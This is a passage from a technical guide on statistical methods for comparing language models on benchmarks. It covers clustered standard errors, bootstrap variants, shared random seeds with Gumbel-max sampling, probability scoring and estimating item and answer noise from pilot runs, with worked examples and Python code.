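| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
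| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

For DROP, the ratio implies a design effect of 9.3, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,035 independent ones. A 95% interval that ignores the clustering would contain the true score less than half the time. If the clusters within each test were equal in size, the implied values of ρ would be about 0.54 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.28 for MGSM. The correction for RACE-H is small because each passage has only three or four questions, and these are only weakly related.

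The threefold gap on DROP comes from questions that share a passage. An evaluator who takes one answer per question would still report a standard error a third of the right size, and averaging ten answers per question wouldn't fix it. The paper that introduces *evalci* attributes the gap to repeated sampling of the same item, which would wrongly imply that this evaluator has nothing to correct. Pooling repeated answers is a separate mistake, and it made the pooled intervals of Zhou and colleagues too narrow for new problems.

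### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap can also give a clustered interval if the analyst resamples whole clusters and takes the middle 95% of the resulting mean differences. The `cluster_ci` function in *evalci* works this way. Resampling single items instead makes the interval too narrow, as the ordinary formula does.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the cluster bootstrap to test whether fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, such as its willingness to accept human oversight. Each of the two test sets has 180 prompts, made up of six paraphrases of each of 30 seed questions. Kaplan pairs two model versions' answers to each prompt and resamples whole seed questions 10,000 times, so that paraphrases of the same question don't count as independent evidence.

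Kaplan also compared two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. On one test set, 2 of 40 intervals excluded zero, as expected at the 95% level. This is a useful check on the software and the treatment of answer noise, but it can't validate the choice of clusters. Two samples from one model differ only in answer noise, which is independent across prompts, so a bootstrap of single prompts would probably have passed too.

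### Which level to cluster at

Benchmark items can often be grouped in several ways. A coding task, for example, belongs to both a repository and a programming language. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes the effects of choosing the wrong grouping. If the clusters are too small, the calculation leaves out real correlations, which leads to false positives. This gets worse as the number of observations per cluster grows. If the clusters are too large, the calculation estimates correlations that are really zero, which reduces power and, when there are few clusters, also causes some false positives.

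Cameron and Miller advise erring towards larger clusters until there may be too few of them. They consider it reasonable to try broader and broader groupings and stop once the standard error changes little. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) reject this approach in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* They argue that the right level depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatment, and that correlation within groups isn't by itself a reason to cluster. Suppose a researcher draws people at random from a country and averages their incomes. Incomes are correlated within regions, so clustering by region would widen the interval, but the ordinary standard error is correct because the researcher sampled individuals rather than regions.

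Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated this in an earlier version of the paper, circulated under the same title. Their population has ten million units in 100 groups, and a treatment has an effect of +1 in half the groups and −1 in the other half, so the average effect is zero. They repeatedly drew about 1% of all units at random. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors were about seven times larger than ordinary ones, and the intervals based on them always contained the true average. But if the 100 groups had been a random selection from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would have been correct and the ordinary ones far too small. An analyst cannot tell from the sample alone whether it includes all the groups in the population or a random selection of them.

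In a paired evaluation both models answer every item, so the choice of clusters depends on how items are sampled, not on how they are assigned to models. One way to apply the argument is to imagine the test's makers producing a new edition and to cluster by the largest unit they would replace. For DROP, that unit is the passage. A test with a fixed list of school subjects would keep the subjects and replace the questions, so the subject is not a cluster, even if scores are similar within each subject.

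In MGSM, which has 250 problems, each in ten languages, the choice of cluster depends on the claim. For a claim about performance in these ten languages, the cluster is the problem. A claim about languages in general needs two-way clustering. Cameron and Miller compute the two-way variance by adding the variance clustered by problem to the variance clustered by language, then subtracting the variance clustered by problem-language combination. Ten languages are very few for this purpose. Clustering by the combination alone would be a mistake, because each combination contains a single question and the result is the ordinary standard error.

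On the fixed-benchmark target, a new edition would replace nothing, so clustering by item or passage gives an interval that is too wide.

Some cases fall in between, where the sample includes a large share of all existing clusters. Abadie and colleagues regress earnings on college attendance for 2.6 million people in the 50 US states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia. The ordinary standard error is 0.0012 and the clustered one is 0.0269. Their corrected version, which accounts for every state being in the sample, is 0.0035. When only part of a benchmark is run, the factor (1 − n/N₀) from the first section makes a similar correction.

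Benchmark makers rarely draw passages or repositories at random from a defined list, so there may be no sampling procedure to determine how to cluster the standard errors. The best guide is then the claim the evaluator wants to make. Someone who wants to know how a model will do on unfamiliar repositories should cluster by repository, even if the makers picked the repositories by hand.

### Too few clusters

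The clustered variance is computed from G squared totals, one per cluster. Each one is a very poor estimate of its cluster's variance, and the method works only because the errors average out over many clusters. A test with 5,000 questions on eight repositories gives only eight totals. The variance estimate also tends to be too small, because the sample mean is pulled towards the clusters in the sample, which shrinks their residuals.

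Cameron and Miller say that "few" clusters can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, depending on the situation, even when clusters are of equal size. MacKinnon and colleagues find no number that is always safe, since 20 clusters can be enough in favourable cases and 200 may be too few in unfavourable ones. The danger is greatest when a single cluster dominates the data. In simulations they cite with 201 clusters, one of which held half the observations, tests at the 5% level had a false-positive rate approaching 50%.

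The simplest remedy is to multiply the variance by G/(G − 1) and replace 1.96 with the multiplier from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The t multiplier is 2.01 for 50 clusters, 2.26 for 10 and 3.18 for 4. In the invented table, the standard error of A's lead rises from 15.3 to 17.7 points, and the interval becomes −31 to 81. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that this adjustment is often not enough when there are few clusters, and recommend two further methods.

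The jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time, recomputes the estimate, and derives the variance from how much the estimate moves:

Var = [(G − 1)/G] × Σ_g (estimate without cluster g − full estimate)².

For a mean with clusters of equal size, this gives the same 17.7 points. When sizes differ, it tends to be more reliable than the standard formula. It also shows which clusters affect the result most. Without passage 1, A's lead in the invented table falls from 25 points to 8.

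The wild cluster bootstrap keeps all the clusters but randomly flips the sign of whole clusters of residuals. When used to test whether two models are equally good, it differs from the permutation test in the previous section in two ways. All the differences in a cluster flip together, and the test statistic is the mean divided by its clustered standard error rather than the mean itself. In the invented table, only passages 1 and 2 have a nonzero total. Their signs agree in half of the 16 possible patterns, and those patterns give a ratio as large as the observed one. The p-value is therefore 0.5, even though the lead looked significant in the ordinary paired analysis.

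With G clusters there are only 2^G sign patterns, and reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^G, or about 0.06 for five clusters and 0.03 for six. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a variant that multiplies each cluster by one of six random values instead of two, which gives many more patterns. They prefer the wild cluster bootstrap to the ordinary cluster bootstrap for regressions and means, partly because the ordinary one draws large clusters too often in some samples and too rarely in others. No method can make up for having very few clusters, so an evaluator with five repositories should look for more before choosing among corrections.

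### How mistakes show in the output

Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which lets readers spot several of these problems. Evaluators with the item-level data can look for others.

| Mistake | Sign in the output |
|---|---|
| Counting repeated answers as independent | The standard error keeps shrinking towards zero as K grows, with no new items |
| Clustering by item when items share passages | The standard error rises when the analyst clusters by passage |
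| Clustering by a combination of two groupings | The number of clusters is close to the number of observations, and the standard error hardly changes |
| Clustering by categories that nobody sampled | The "clusters" are a complete list, such as all subjects on the test, and the interval is very wide |
| Clustering when the target is a fixed benchmark | Reruns on the same items agree much more closely than the interval implies |
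| Using 1.96 with few or very unequal clusters | Leaving out one cluster changes the estimate or the conclusion |
| Pooling answers when K varies between items | The reported mean differs from the average of the item means |

Cameron and Miller note that a clustered standard error can legitimately be slightly below the ordinary one, either by chance when clustering has little effect or because observations in a cluster are negatively correlated. If it is far below, the most likely explanation is that there are too few clusters to estimate it.

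## Reducing answer noise without more samples

Pairing removes the effect of item difficulty that two models share, but not the answer noise of either model. Averaging more answers per item reduces that noise but requires more model calls. An evaluator can also give both models the same random numbers, score the probability of the right answer instead of a sampled answer, or lower the sampling temperature. Shared random numbers and probability scoring can help a lot, but only under fairly narrow conditions. Lowering the temperature mostly turns answer noise into item noise.

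### Common random numbers

The idea of sharing random numbers comes from simulation. Suppose a shop owner simulates a day with one cashier and a day with two, to see how much the second cashier shortens the queue. If each simulation draws its own customers, one simulation may get a busier day by chance. Using the same customers and arrival times in both ensures that the difference in queues comes from the cashiers.

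*Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) starts from the same identity as paired analysis, that a positive covariance between two results lowers the variance of their difference. Each system determines the variance of its own result, but whoever runs the simulation controls the covariance. Independent runs make the covariance zero, so experimenters use common random numbers to try to make it positive.

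Using the same random numbers for both models can raise the variance of the difference between their scores. Suppose model A answers correctly when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.5, and model B when it falls above 0.5. Each is right half the time, but if they share the number, exactly one of them is right on every attempt. The variance of the difference is then 1, compared with 0.5 for independent numbers. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* (Wright and Ramsay, 1979) reports the same problem in a typical inventory model, where sharing produced negative correlation and raised the variance.

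Glasserman and Yao attribute the benefit of giving two systems the same random numbers to two properties. A change in the random numbers should move both systems' results in the same direction, and similar systems should give similar results given the same numbers. Whether these properties hold for language models depends largely on the sampler.

### The Gumbel-max sampler

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random. The Gumbel-max sampler does so in three steps:

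1. For each token t, draw a random number u_t between 0 and 1 and convert it to g_t = −log(−log u_t). This noise follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
2. Add g_t to the logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Pick the token with the largest sum.

The sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, so the model's output distribution is unchanged. The noise g_t doesn't depend on the model, so two models can use the same g_t at the same step.

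Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, apply this to model comparisons. In their two-token example, labelled here for clarity, model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and model B gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Here are three possible draws of the noise.

| Noise for "yes", "no" | A's sums for "yes", "no" | A picks | B's sums for "yes", "no" | B picks |
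|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50 | −0.31, −0.42 | yes | −0.16, −0.70 | yes |
| 0.20, 0.80 | −0.31, −0.12 | no | −0.16, −0.40 | yes |
| 0.20, 1.50 | −0.31, 0.58 | no | −0.16, 0.30 | no |

Each model's answer depends only on the gap between the two noise values. Model A answers "no" when the noise for "no" exceeds the noise for "yes" by more than log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and model B answers "no" when the gap is more than log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With shared noise, both models answer "yes" 60% of the time, both answer "no" 30% of the time, and they differ the remaining 10%. With independent noise, they would differ 46% of the time.

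The shared noise can never produce "yes" from A and "no" from B, because B gives "yes" higher odds than A does. This property is called counterfactual stability. It prevents one model from being right exactly when the other is wrong, at least when there are only two possible answers.

Other samplers can also work if they meet two conditions given in *Coupling simulations and the "reparametrisation trick"*, a blog post about simulated clinical trials. They must use the same number of random draws whatever the probabilities are, and their choices must change as little as possible when the probabilities change slightly. In the post's test of the R language's standard function for weighted random choice, 982 of 1,000 choices stayed the same when the weights changed slightly and the seed was kept fixed. R's function for drawing from the hypergeometric distribution passed with small parameters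 but failed with large ones, because it switches to a different algorithm.

### The effect on the variance

The paired variance without sharing is (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n. To see what sharing changes, write the difference between the k-th answers to item i as

d_ik = (x_A,i − x_B,i) + (ε_A,ik − ε_B,ik).

The first bracket is the true difference on the item, and its variance across items is ω². The second bracket is answer noise, and its variance for a fixed item is σ_A,i² + σ_B,i² − 2γ_i, where γ_i is the covariance between the two models' scores on that item. If the two models' answers are sampled independently, γ_i is zero.

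Now give each model K answers per item, with fresh noise for each k. Averaging divides the second variance by K and the total by n, as before:

**Var(mean difference) = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2γ)/K)/n**

Here γ is the average of the γ_i. In the two-token example, if "yes" is correct, both models are right together 60% of the time, so γ = 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18. The answer noise falls by four fifths, from 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 to 0.09.

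If both models have answer noise σ² and their scores within an item have correlation r, the answer-noise term becomes 2σ²(1 − r)/K. Sharing then has the same effect as multiplying K by 1/(1 − r), or by four when r = 0.75. It doesn't reduce ω², as this invented case with 100 items, ω² = 0.02 and σ² = 0.15 shows:

| Answers per item and model | Standard error, independent noise | Standard error, shared noise (r = 0.75) |
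|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| no limit | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

Corvelo Benz and colleagues state the gain as twice the covariance of the two models' scores over both items and noise. As written, that covariance also includes the effect of shared item difficulty, which ordinary pairing already removes. The identity holds when the covariance is computed within each item, as they do in their later proofs and plots.

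The analyst doesn't need to estimate γ to get a correct standard error, because the usual paired formula, applied to the item means of the differences, already accounts for it. But formulas that compute each model's answer noise separately and add the two, as Wang's estimators do, assume independent sampling, so they will overstate the noise when the models share random numbers.

### Results on real models

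Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, plus three quantized copies of the largest, which store its weights at lower precision. They ran each multiple-choice question from MMLU ten times at temperature 0.7 and told the models to reply with a single letter. On college computer science, comparing the 1B and 3B models with shared noise took 40% fewer samples to reach the same error in the estimated difference. For the most similar pairs of models, the reduction reached 75%.

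A sample here is one question answered with one seed, so the error includes both item noise and answer noise. Sharing seeds can't reduce the item noise, so the answer noise must have fallen by at least these percentages.

The gain disappears when the models are very different. On grade-school mathematics problems and on HumanEval, sharing still helped with closely related models, such as the 8B model and its 8-bit copy, but for other pairs the scores were not positively correlated and sharing did not help. The researchers found similar patterns in the Mistral and Qwen families. The method therefore suits a developer checking whether quantization or a small training change has damaged a model, but it is of little use for choosing between two companies' products.

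### Win rates can depend on the noise

Sharing noise doesn't change the expected difference between two models' average scores, because each model's own distribution of answers stays the same. It can change win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to the other's. Suppose each answer is either good or bad, and models A and B give good answers with probabilities p_A and p_B. With independent noise, A wins with probability p_A(1 − p_B). With shared noise and a counterfactually stable sampler, A wins with probability p_A − p_B if p_A > p_B, and never wins otherwise.

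This can change a ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct a case with three models and two equally common prompts:

| Model | Chance of a good answer, prompts 1 and 2 | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 1 comes last with independent noise and first with shared noise. The ranking also changed in practice, though less, in a test using 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4o as the judge. With independent noise, the 8B model and its 8-bit copy tied for first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the 8B model alone ranked first. Ties between these two models rose by 24%.

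The researchers suggest that the apparent advantage of some models in existing rankings may come from randomness in generation. The constructed case supports a narrower conclusion, that the reversal comes from ignoring ties. Wins minus losses equal p_A − p_B whether or not the models share noise, so counting a tie as half a win would give the same ranking either way, and that ranking would match the order of average quality (70%, 69% and 69.5%). With more than two levels of quality, however, even wins minus losses can depend on how the evaluator pairs the answers, so evaluators who report win rates should state whether the models shared noise.

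### Access, vocabulary and long answers

Sharing noise between models requires control of the sampler or access to the full set of token probabilities. Developers have both for their own models, and anyone can get them for models with public weights, but customers of a commercial service usually can't. The models also need the same vocabulary, since each noise value is assigned to a token. Corvelo Benz and colleagues handled small vocabulary differences within a model family by giving missing tokens a probability of zero. For unrelated vocabularies, they suggest converting both models to work character by character, which requires approximations that might alter their relative performance.

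Long answers are a more basic obstacle because once the models choose different tokens, each continues from its own text, and the same noise then acts on different probabilities. If two models had a 1% chance of first choosing different tokens at each step, 37% of their answers would still be identical after 100 tokens and fewer than 1% after 500. Even if both then make the same argument, a given word may come a few tokens later in one answer than in the other, so different noise affects its selection. The MMLU and mathematics experiments avoided most of this problem because their prompts requested a single letter or number.

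*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with three later checkpoints from reinforcement learning, on open-ended prompts with answers of up to 768 tokens. Sharing noise token by token gave standard errors 0.83 to 0.88 times those of independent sampling, which means 23% to 32% less variance from answer noise. Sharing noise therefore still helps with long answers from closely related models, though the reduction is well below the 75% for the most similar pairs on multiple-choice questions.

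They also tested a method that couples whole answers instead of tokens:

1. Draw an answer from the base model, and compute the probability that each model gives to that entire answer.
2. If the updated model gives it at least as much probability as the base model, reuse it as the updated model's answer.
3. Otherwise, reuse it with probability equal to the ratio of the two. If it isn't reused, draw a new answer from those the updated model favours more than the base model does, in proportion to the excess.

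This is a maximal coupling, meaning no other method makes the two answers identical more often while preserving each model's distribution. It cut the answer-noise variance by 40% to 49% in the same experiment, but finding the replacement answers takes extra computation.

### Scoring only what differs

Identical answers also save money on grading. If both models give the same answer to an item, the difference between their grades is zero whatever the grade, so an evaluator who only wants the difference doesn't need to have that answer graded. A cache of earlier grades already prevents paying twice for the same text. Zhang and colleagues don't grade matching answers at all, and the estimated difference and its standard error stay exactly the same. The item must remain in the average as a zero, because dropping it would exaggerate the difference between the models.

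The share of grades an evaluator can skip depends on how often the two models give the same answer. For lightly modified versions of two small models, maximal coupling made about 56% and 90% of the remaining grades unnecessary, compared with 4% and 40% for token-by-token sharing and almost none for independent sampling. The share also shrinks as training continues. In the reinforcement-learning runs, an evaluator comparing a trained model with the base model could skip 60% to 80% of grades at step 10 but only 6% to 7% at step 250. An evaluator who also wants the base model's own score needs every grade.

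Zhang and colleagues combined maximal coupling with selective grading. They reached a given level of precision with eight answers per prompt instead of 16, and cut the total cost of generation and grading by 46% to 51%. They chose that level after the runs, and it accounts for only answer noise. An evaluator estimating performance on the wider population of items would gain less, because item noise remains. Most of the benefit in this comparison came from the coupling. For the joint comparison of all three checkpoints with the base model, selective grading lowered the cost by only about 2% beyond caching.

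### Choosing the seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. The simplest way to share noise is to start both models' evaluations with the same seed, but this fails if each evaluation draws all its random numbers from one generator. Suppose model A's answer to the first item has 200 tokens and model B's has 250. Model B has used more random numbers, so it starts the second item at a different point in the sequence, and the models no longer share noise on any later item.

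*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same fault in epidemic simulations. If the program makes an extra random draw for each vaccinated person to determine whether the vaccine worked, every later draw gets a different random number, so even a vaccine with no effect changes who infects whom.

Resetting the generator to the same seed before every item fixes the alignment, but it can push answers to different questions towards the same option. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this by running Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM 100 times on 500 MMLU questions, with the same seed for every question within a run. vLLM's sampler is equivalent to Gumbel-max, so all 500 questions in a run received the same noise at the first token. When that noise favoured "B", the model leaned towards "B" on every question it was unsure about.

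With a shared seed, the shares of A, B, C and D answers varied from pass to pass 11.8 times as much as they would by chance. When every answer had its own seed, the ratio was 1.03. Ali also found strong correlations between unrelated questions with the shared seed, but no detectable ones with separate seeds.

The total score gave no sign of the problem. A pass that favoured "B" gained on questions where "B" was correct and lost on the others, and MMLU's correct letters are nearly balanced. On a test where most correct answers are "yes", the gains and losses wouldn't cancel. If c is the average covariance between two items' answer noise within a pass, the variance of a model's mean score increases by

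(n − 1)c/(nK),

which hardly changes as n grows. With 1,000 items, one answer each and an accuracy of 50%, the usual standard error is 1.6 points. A covariance of only 0.001 raises the true value to 3.5 points, and clustering by item doesn't reveal it.

The solution is to compute each seed from the identity of the answer it will produce. Buffalo and colleagues do this for simulated events by making every random draw a fixed function of a base seed and an event identifier. For a model comparison, the equivalent is

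**seed = hash(experiment, item, answer number)**

where a hash is a function that turns its inputs into a number that looks random. The model's name is left out on purpose.

| Model | Item | Answer | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 1 | hash(experiment, 17, 1) |
| B | 17 | 1 | hash(experiment, 17, 1), the same |
| A | 17 | 2 | hash(experiment, 17, 2) |
| A | 18 | 1 | hash(experiment, 18, 1) |

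Adding the item and answer numbers instead of hashing them would give item 17, answer 2 the same seed as item 18, answer 1. Each item needs a permanent identifier rather than its position in a queue, and the hash must give the same result every time the program runs (Python's built-in `hash` function normally doesn't for text). If an agent task has its own source of randomness, such as a simulated customer, that source should have a separate seed so that a longer answer from one model doesn't shift the customer's behaviour.

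An evaluator can test whether seeds are shared correctly by running one model against itself. The two sets of answers should be identical, apart from rare differences caused by the hardware. Using a single seed for the whole pass would also produce identical answers, so the evaluator should separately check that different items have different seeds.

Fixing the seed makes a score repeatable but no more precise. Another seed would have given another score, and the standard error has to account for that variation.

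### Scoring token probabilities

When the answer is a single token, the evaluator can score the item by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, without sampling. If that probability is 0.7, the model's expected score on the item is 0.7, and the evaluator records 0.7 instead of a 0 or a 1. In the notation of the first section, the score equals x_i and ε is zero. Miller recommends this method wherever it is available. If expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, it removes two thirds of the variance of a single-answer evaluation, as much as unlimited repeated answers would.

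Recording answer probabilities directly weakens the case for shared noise on multiple-choice tests. In the two-token example, sharing reduced the answer noise from 0.45 to 0.09, but recording the probabilities, 0.6 and 0.7, reduces it to zero. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge this for questions with two possible answers, and they used MMLU because it clearly shows the effect of sharing noise. Shared noise is more useful for answers of several tokens, where the evaluator can't easily add up the probabilities of all correct responses.

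The evaluator must use the same probabilities the sampler would use. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A probability of 0.6 for one of two tokens becomes 0.64 at a temperature of 0.7. If a model can write the correct letter in several ways, for example with or without a space before it, the evaluator has to add the probabilities of each.

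Probability scoring doesn't work for models that reason before answering. A model's chance of success is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, but the probability of the final letter depends on the one version it did write. If that reasoning has already reached an answer, the probability will be close to 0 or 1, and most of the noise remains.

### Lowering the temperature

At temperature 0, the model always picks its most probable token, so repeated answers are identical and the answer noise is zero. Miller advises against using this to reduce variance. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, the model's chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The average stays at 50%, but the variance of the item means rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

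With one answer per item, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperature 1 and temperature 0, so lowering the temperature doesn't reduce it. Lowering the temperature also means that averaging repeated answers no longer improves the estimate. On 100 items, the standard error at temperature 1 is 5.0 points with one answer per item and can fall to 2.9 with repeated answers, while at temperature 0 it stays at 5.0.

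Lowering the temperature to 0 can also change the average score. If the items' chances of success are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0, and the variance of the item means grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. In a paired comparison, rounding each chance to 0 or 1 can exaggerate small differences between models and hide large ones. Two models with chances of 0.48 and 0.52 on a true-or-false question score 0 and 1 at temperature 0, while models with chances of 0.6 and 0.9 both score 1.

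Wang found the same trade-off between the two kinds of noise in real comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short Python programs. Most of the paired variance was answer noise at temperature 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. An evaluator taking one answer per item would therefore have gained almost nothing from the lower temperature, and one averaging many answers would have done better at 0.8. Wang notes that results with written-out reasoning departed from the usual pattern at low temperature, so the total may not stay constant for reasoning models.

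A low temperature is the right choice when people will use the model at that temperature. The evaluator then accepts the resulting split between item noise and answer noise. At temperature zero, a second answer to the same item adds almost no information.

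## Estimating the two kinds of noise from a pilot

Whether a second answer to an item is worth sampling depends on how much of the variance comes from item noise and how much from answer noise. An evaluator can measure both in a pilot, a small trial run in which each model answers some of the items at least twice.

The evaluator needs separate estimates of the two kinds of noise to predict the standard error at a different number of answers per item, and to compute an interval for a fixed benchmark, which uses answer noise alone. The evaluator doesn't need them to compute the standard error of a finished comparison, because the standard deviation of the item-level differences already includes both kinds of noise.

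### Why one answer per item is not enough

With one answer per item, we can estimate the total variance of the scores, σ_b² + σ_w², but not its two parts. A second answer to the same item has the same expected score but independent answer noise. The difference between the two scores therefore has variance 2σ_w², twice the answer-noise variance, and the covariance between the two scores across items is σ_b², the item-noise variance.

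When scores are 0 or 1, answer noise is half the share of items on which a model's two answers score differently. If a model is right 70% of the time and its two answers score differently on 20% of items, the answer noise is 0.10. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the item noise is 0.21 − 0.10 = 0.11.

### The estimators

With K answers per item, the estimate of answer noise is the variance among the answers to each item, averaged over items:

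**σ̂_w² = (1/n) Σ_i [Σ_k (s_ik − s̄_i)² / (K − 1)]**

The divisor is K − 1 because we measure distances from the item's observed mean s̄_i, which is always closer to the answers than the true expected score is. For 0/1 scores with a share p̂_i correct, the term in brackets equals p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) × K/(K − 1), which is the form Zhou and colleagues use. Without the factor K/(K − 1), a pilot with two answers per item would underestimate the answer noise by half.

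The variance of the item means is σ_b² + σ_w²/K, so the second part has to come off:

**σ̂_b² = Var(s̄_i) − σ̂_w²/K**

The same step gives the difference variance for two models:

**ω̂² = Var(s̄_A,i − s̄_B,i) − σ̂_A²/K_A − σ̂_B²/K_B**

In Python, with one array per model (items in rows, answers in columns):

```python
wA = A.var(axis=1, ddof=1).mean()    # answer noise of model A
wB = B.var(axis=1, ddof=1).mean()
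mA, mB = A.mean(axis=1), B.mean(axis=1)
cA, cB = wA / A.shape[1], wB / B.shape[1]
item_A = mA.var(ddof=1) - cA         # item noise of model A
item_B = mB.var(ddof=1) - cB
omega2 = (mA - mB).var(ddof=1) - cA - cB
```

The setting `ddof=1` matters because numpy divides by K by default, instead of K − 1. Wang keeps the default and then moves the missing amount from item noise to answer noise, which has the same effect. Across items, Wang divides by n, having found in tests that corrections for n increased the error. At 100 items, dividing by n − 1 instead changes the estimate by 1%.

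If the models share random numbers, the last line of the code should instead subtract the within-item variance of the differences, `(A - B).var(axis=1, ddof=1).mean() / K`.

### Four items by hand

Here is an invented pilot with two models and two answers per item.

| Item | A's answers | B's answers | A's mean | B's mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
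| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

An item with one right and one wrong answer has a within-item variance of 0.5, and the other items have a variance of 0. Model A has one item with mixed answers out of four and model B has two, so averaging over the items gives σ̂_A² = 0.125 and σ̂_B² = 0.25.

| Quantity | Variance of the item means or differences | Answer noise to subtract | Estimate |
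|---|---|---|---|
| Item noise, A | 0.229 | 0.125/2 = 0.063 | 0.167 |
| Item noise, B | 0.167 | 0.25/2 = 0.125 | 0.042 |
| Difference variance, ω² | 0.229 | 0.063 + 0.125 = 0.188 | 0.042 |

The correction lowers A's item noise by about a quarter but lowers ω² by more than four fifths. For a test of 100 items with very many answers to each, the predicted standard error of the difference is 2.0 points with the corrected ω² and 4.8 with the uncorrected one. An evaluator who skipped the correction would wrongly conclude that extra answers do little to reduce the standard error.

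### Why more items don't remove the bias

The correction matters most for ω² because pairing removes the difficulty that both models share, leaving a small quantity to estimate, but adds together the two models' remaining answer noise. Without the correction, the estimate is too high by (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K on average. If two models have the same expected score on every item, the true ω² is zero, but their observed item means still differ by chance. Adding items makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this bias, because the chance variation has the same expected size on every item.

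Wang tested this on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, using about 1,000 real answers per question from each of two models as the ground truth. Wang drew five answers per question and resampled the questions to imitate pilots of different sizes. Without the correction, the relative error was about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. The bias formula predicts roughly this error if the two models' combined answer noise is 3.5 times ω², which is consistent with Wang's finding that answer noise is well above item noise for pairs of models on this benchmark.

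Miller does not correct the estimate of ω² and advises computing it from earlier data with K much larger than 1. This works only when (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K is small compared with ω². For closely related models, even K = 10 may be too small. If ω² is 0.02 and σ_A² and σ_B² are both 0.15, the uncorrected estimate averages 0.05.

Leaving out the correction can also make a pilot seem to need far more answers than it does. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the intraclass correlation ρ (the share of variance that lies between items) on GAIA, which tests agents that search the web and use other tools. They estimated item noise by the uncorrected variance of the item means. Their values of ρ fell as they added trials, and they recommended 8 to 16 trials per item for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

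Without the subtraction, ρ/(1 − ρ) is too high by about 1/K. Subtracting 1/K from that ratio and converting the result back to ρ corrects their published values.

| Model and GAIA level | Reported, 2 trials | Reported, 64 trials | Corrected, 2 trials | Corrected, 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, level 1 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, level 2 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, level 3 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
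| GPT-5, level 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, level 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5, level 3 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In five of the six rows, the corrected estimate from two trials is nearly the same as the one from 64. The exception is GPT-4o on level 3, which has only 26 questions and where the model answered 6.6% correctly. So most of the apparent need for more trials came from the missing correction. Mustahsan and colleagues instead attribute the fall to regression to the mean.

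### Comparing a model with itself

Evaluators sometimes compare a model with itself to see how large a difference chance alone produces. The true ω² is zero, and the difference between two independent answers to an item has variance 2σ_w². Passing the same array to the code as both A and B doesn't reproduce this, because each answer is partly compared with itself. The item means cancel, so the code returns a negative estimate of ω² and a total variance of 2σ_w²(1 − 1/K), which is half the correct value when there are two answers per item.

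Wang corrects this by using 2σ̂_w² directly, with the K − 1 divisor. Estimating the covariance by multiplying only scores from different answers to the same item is equivalent. An evaluator with four or more answers per item can also test the whole analysis by splitting each item's answers into two halves and treating the halves as two models.

### How large the pilot should be

Zhou and colleagues tested small pilots on the programming problems described earlier. For each of 14 models, they randomly split the 99 problems in half 200 times, estimated the components from a few runs on one half, and compared them with estimates from the other half. The table shows the average error for ρ and for the variance ceiling, 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², which is the largest factor by which repeated answers could reduce the variance of one model's score. The ranges cover two ways of computing the reference value.

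| Runs in the pilot | Average error in the ceiling | Average error in ρ |
|---|---|---|
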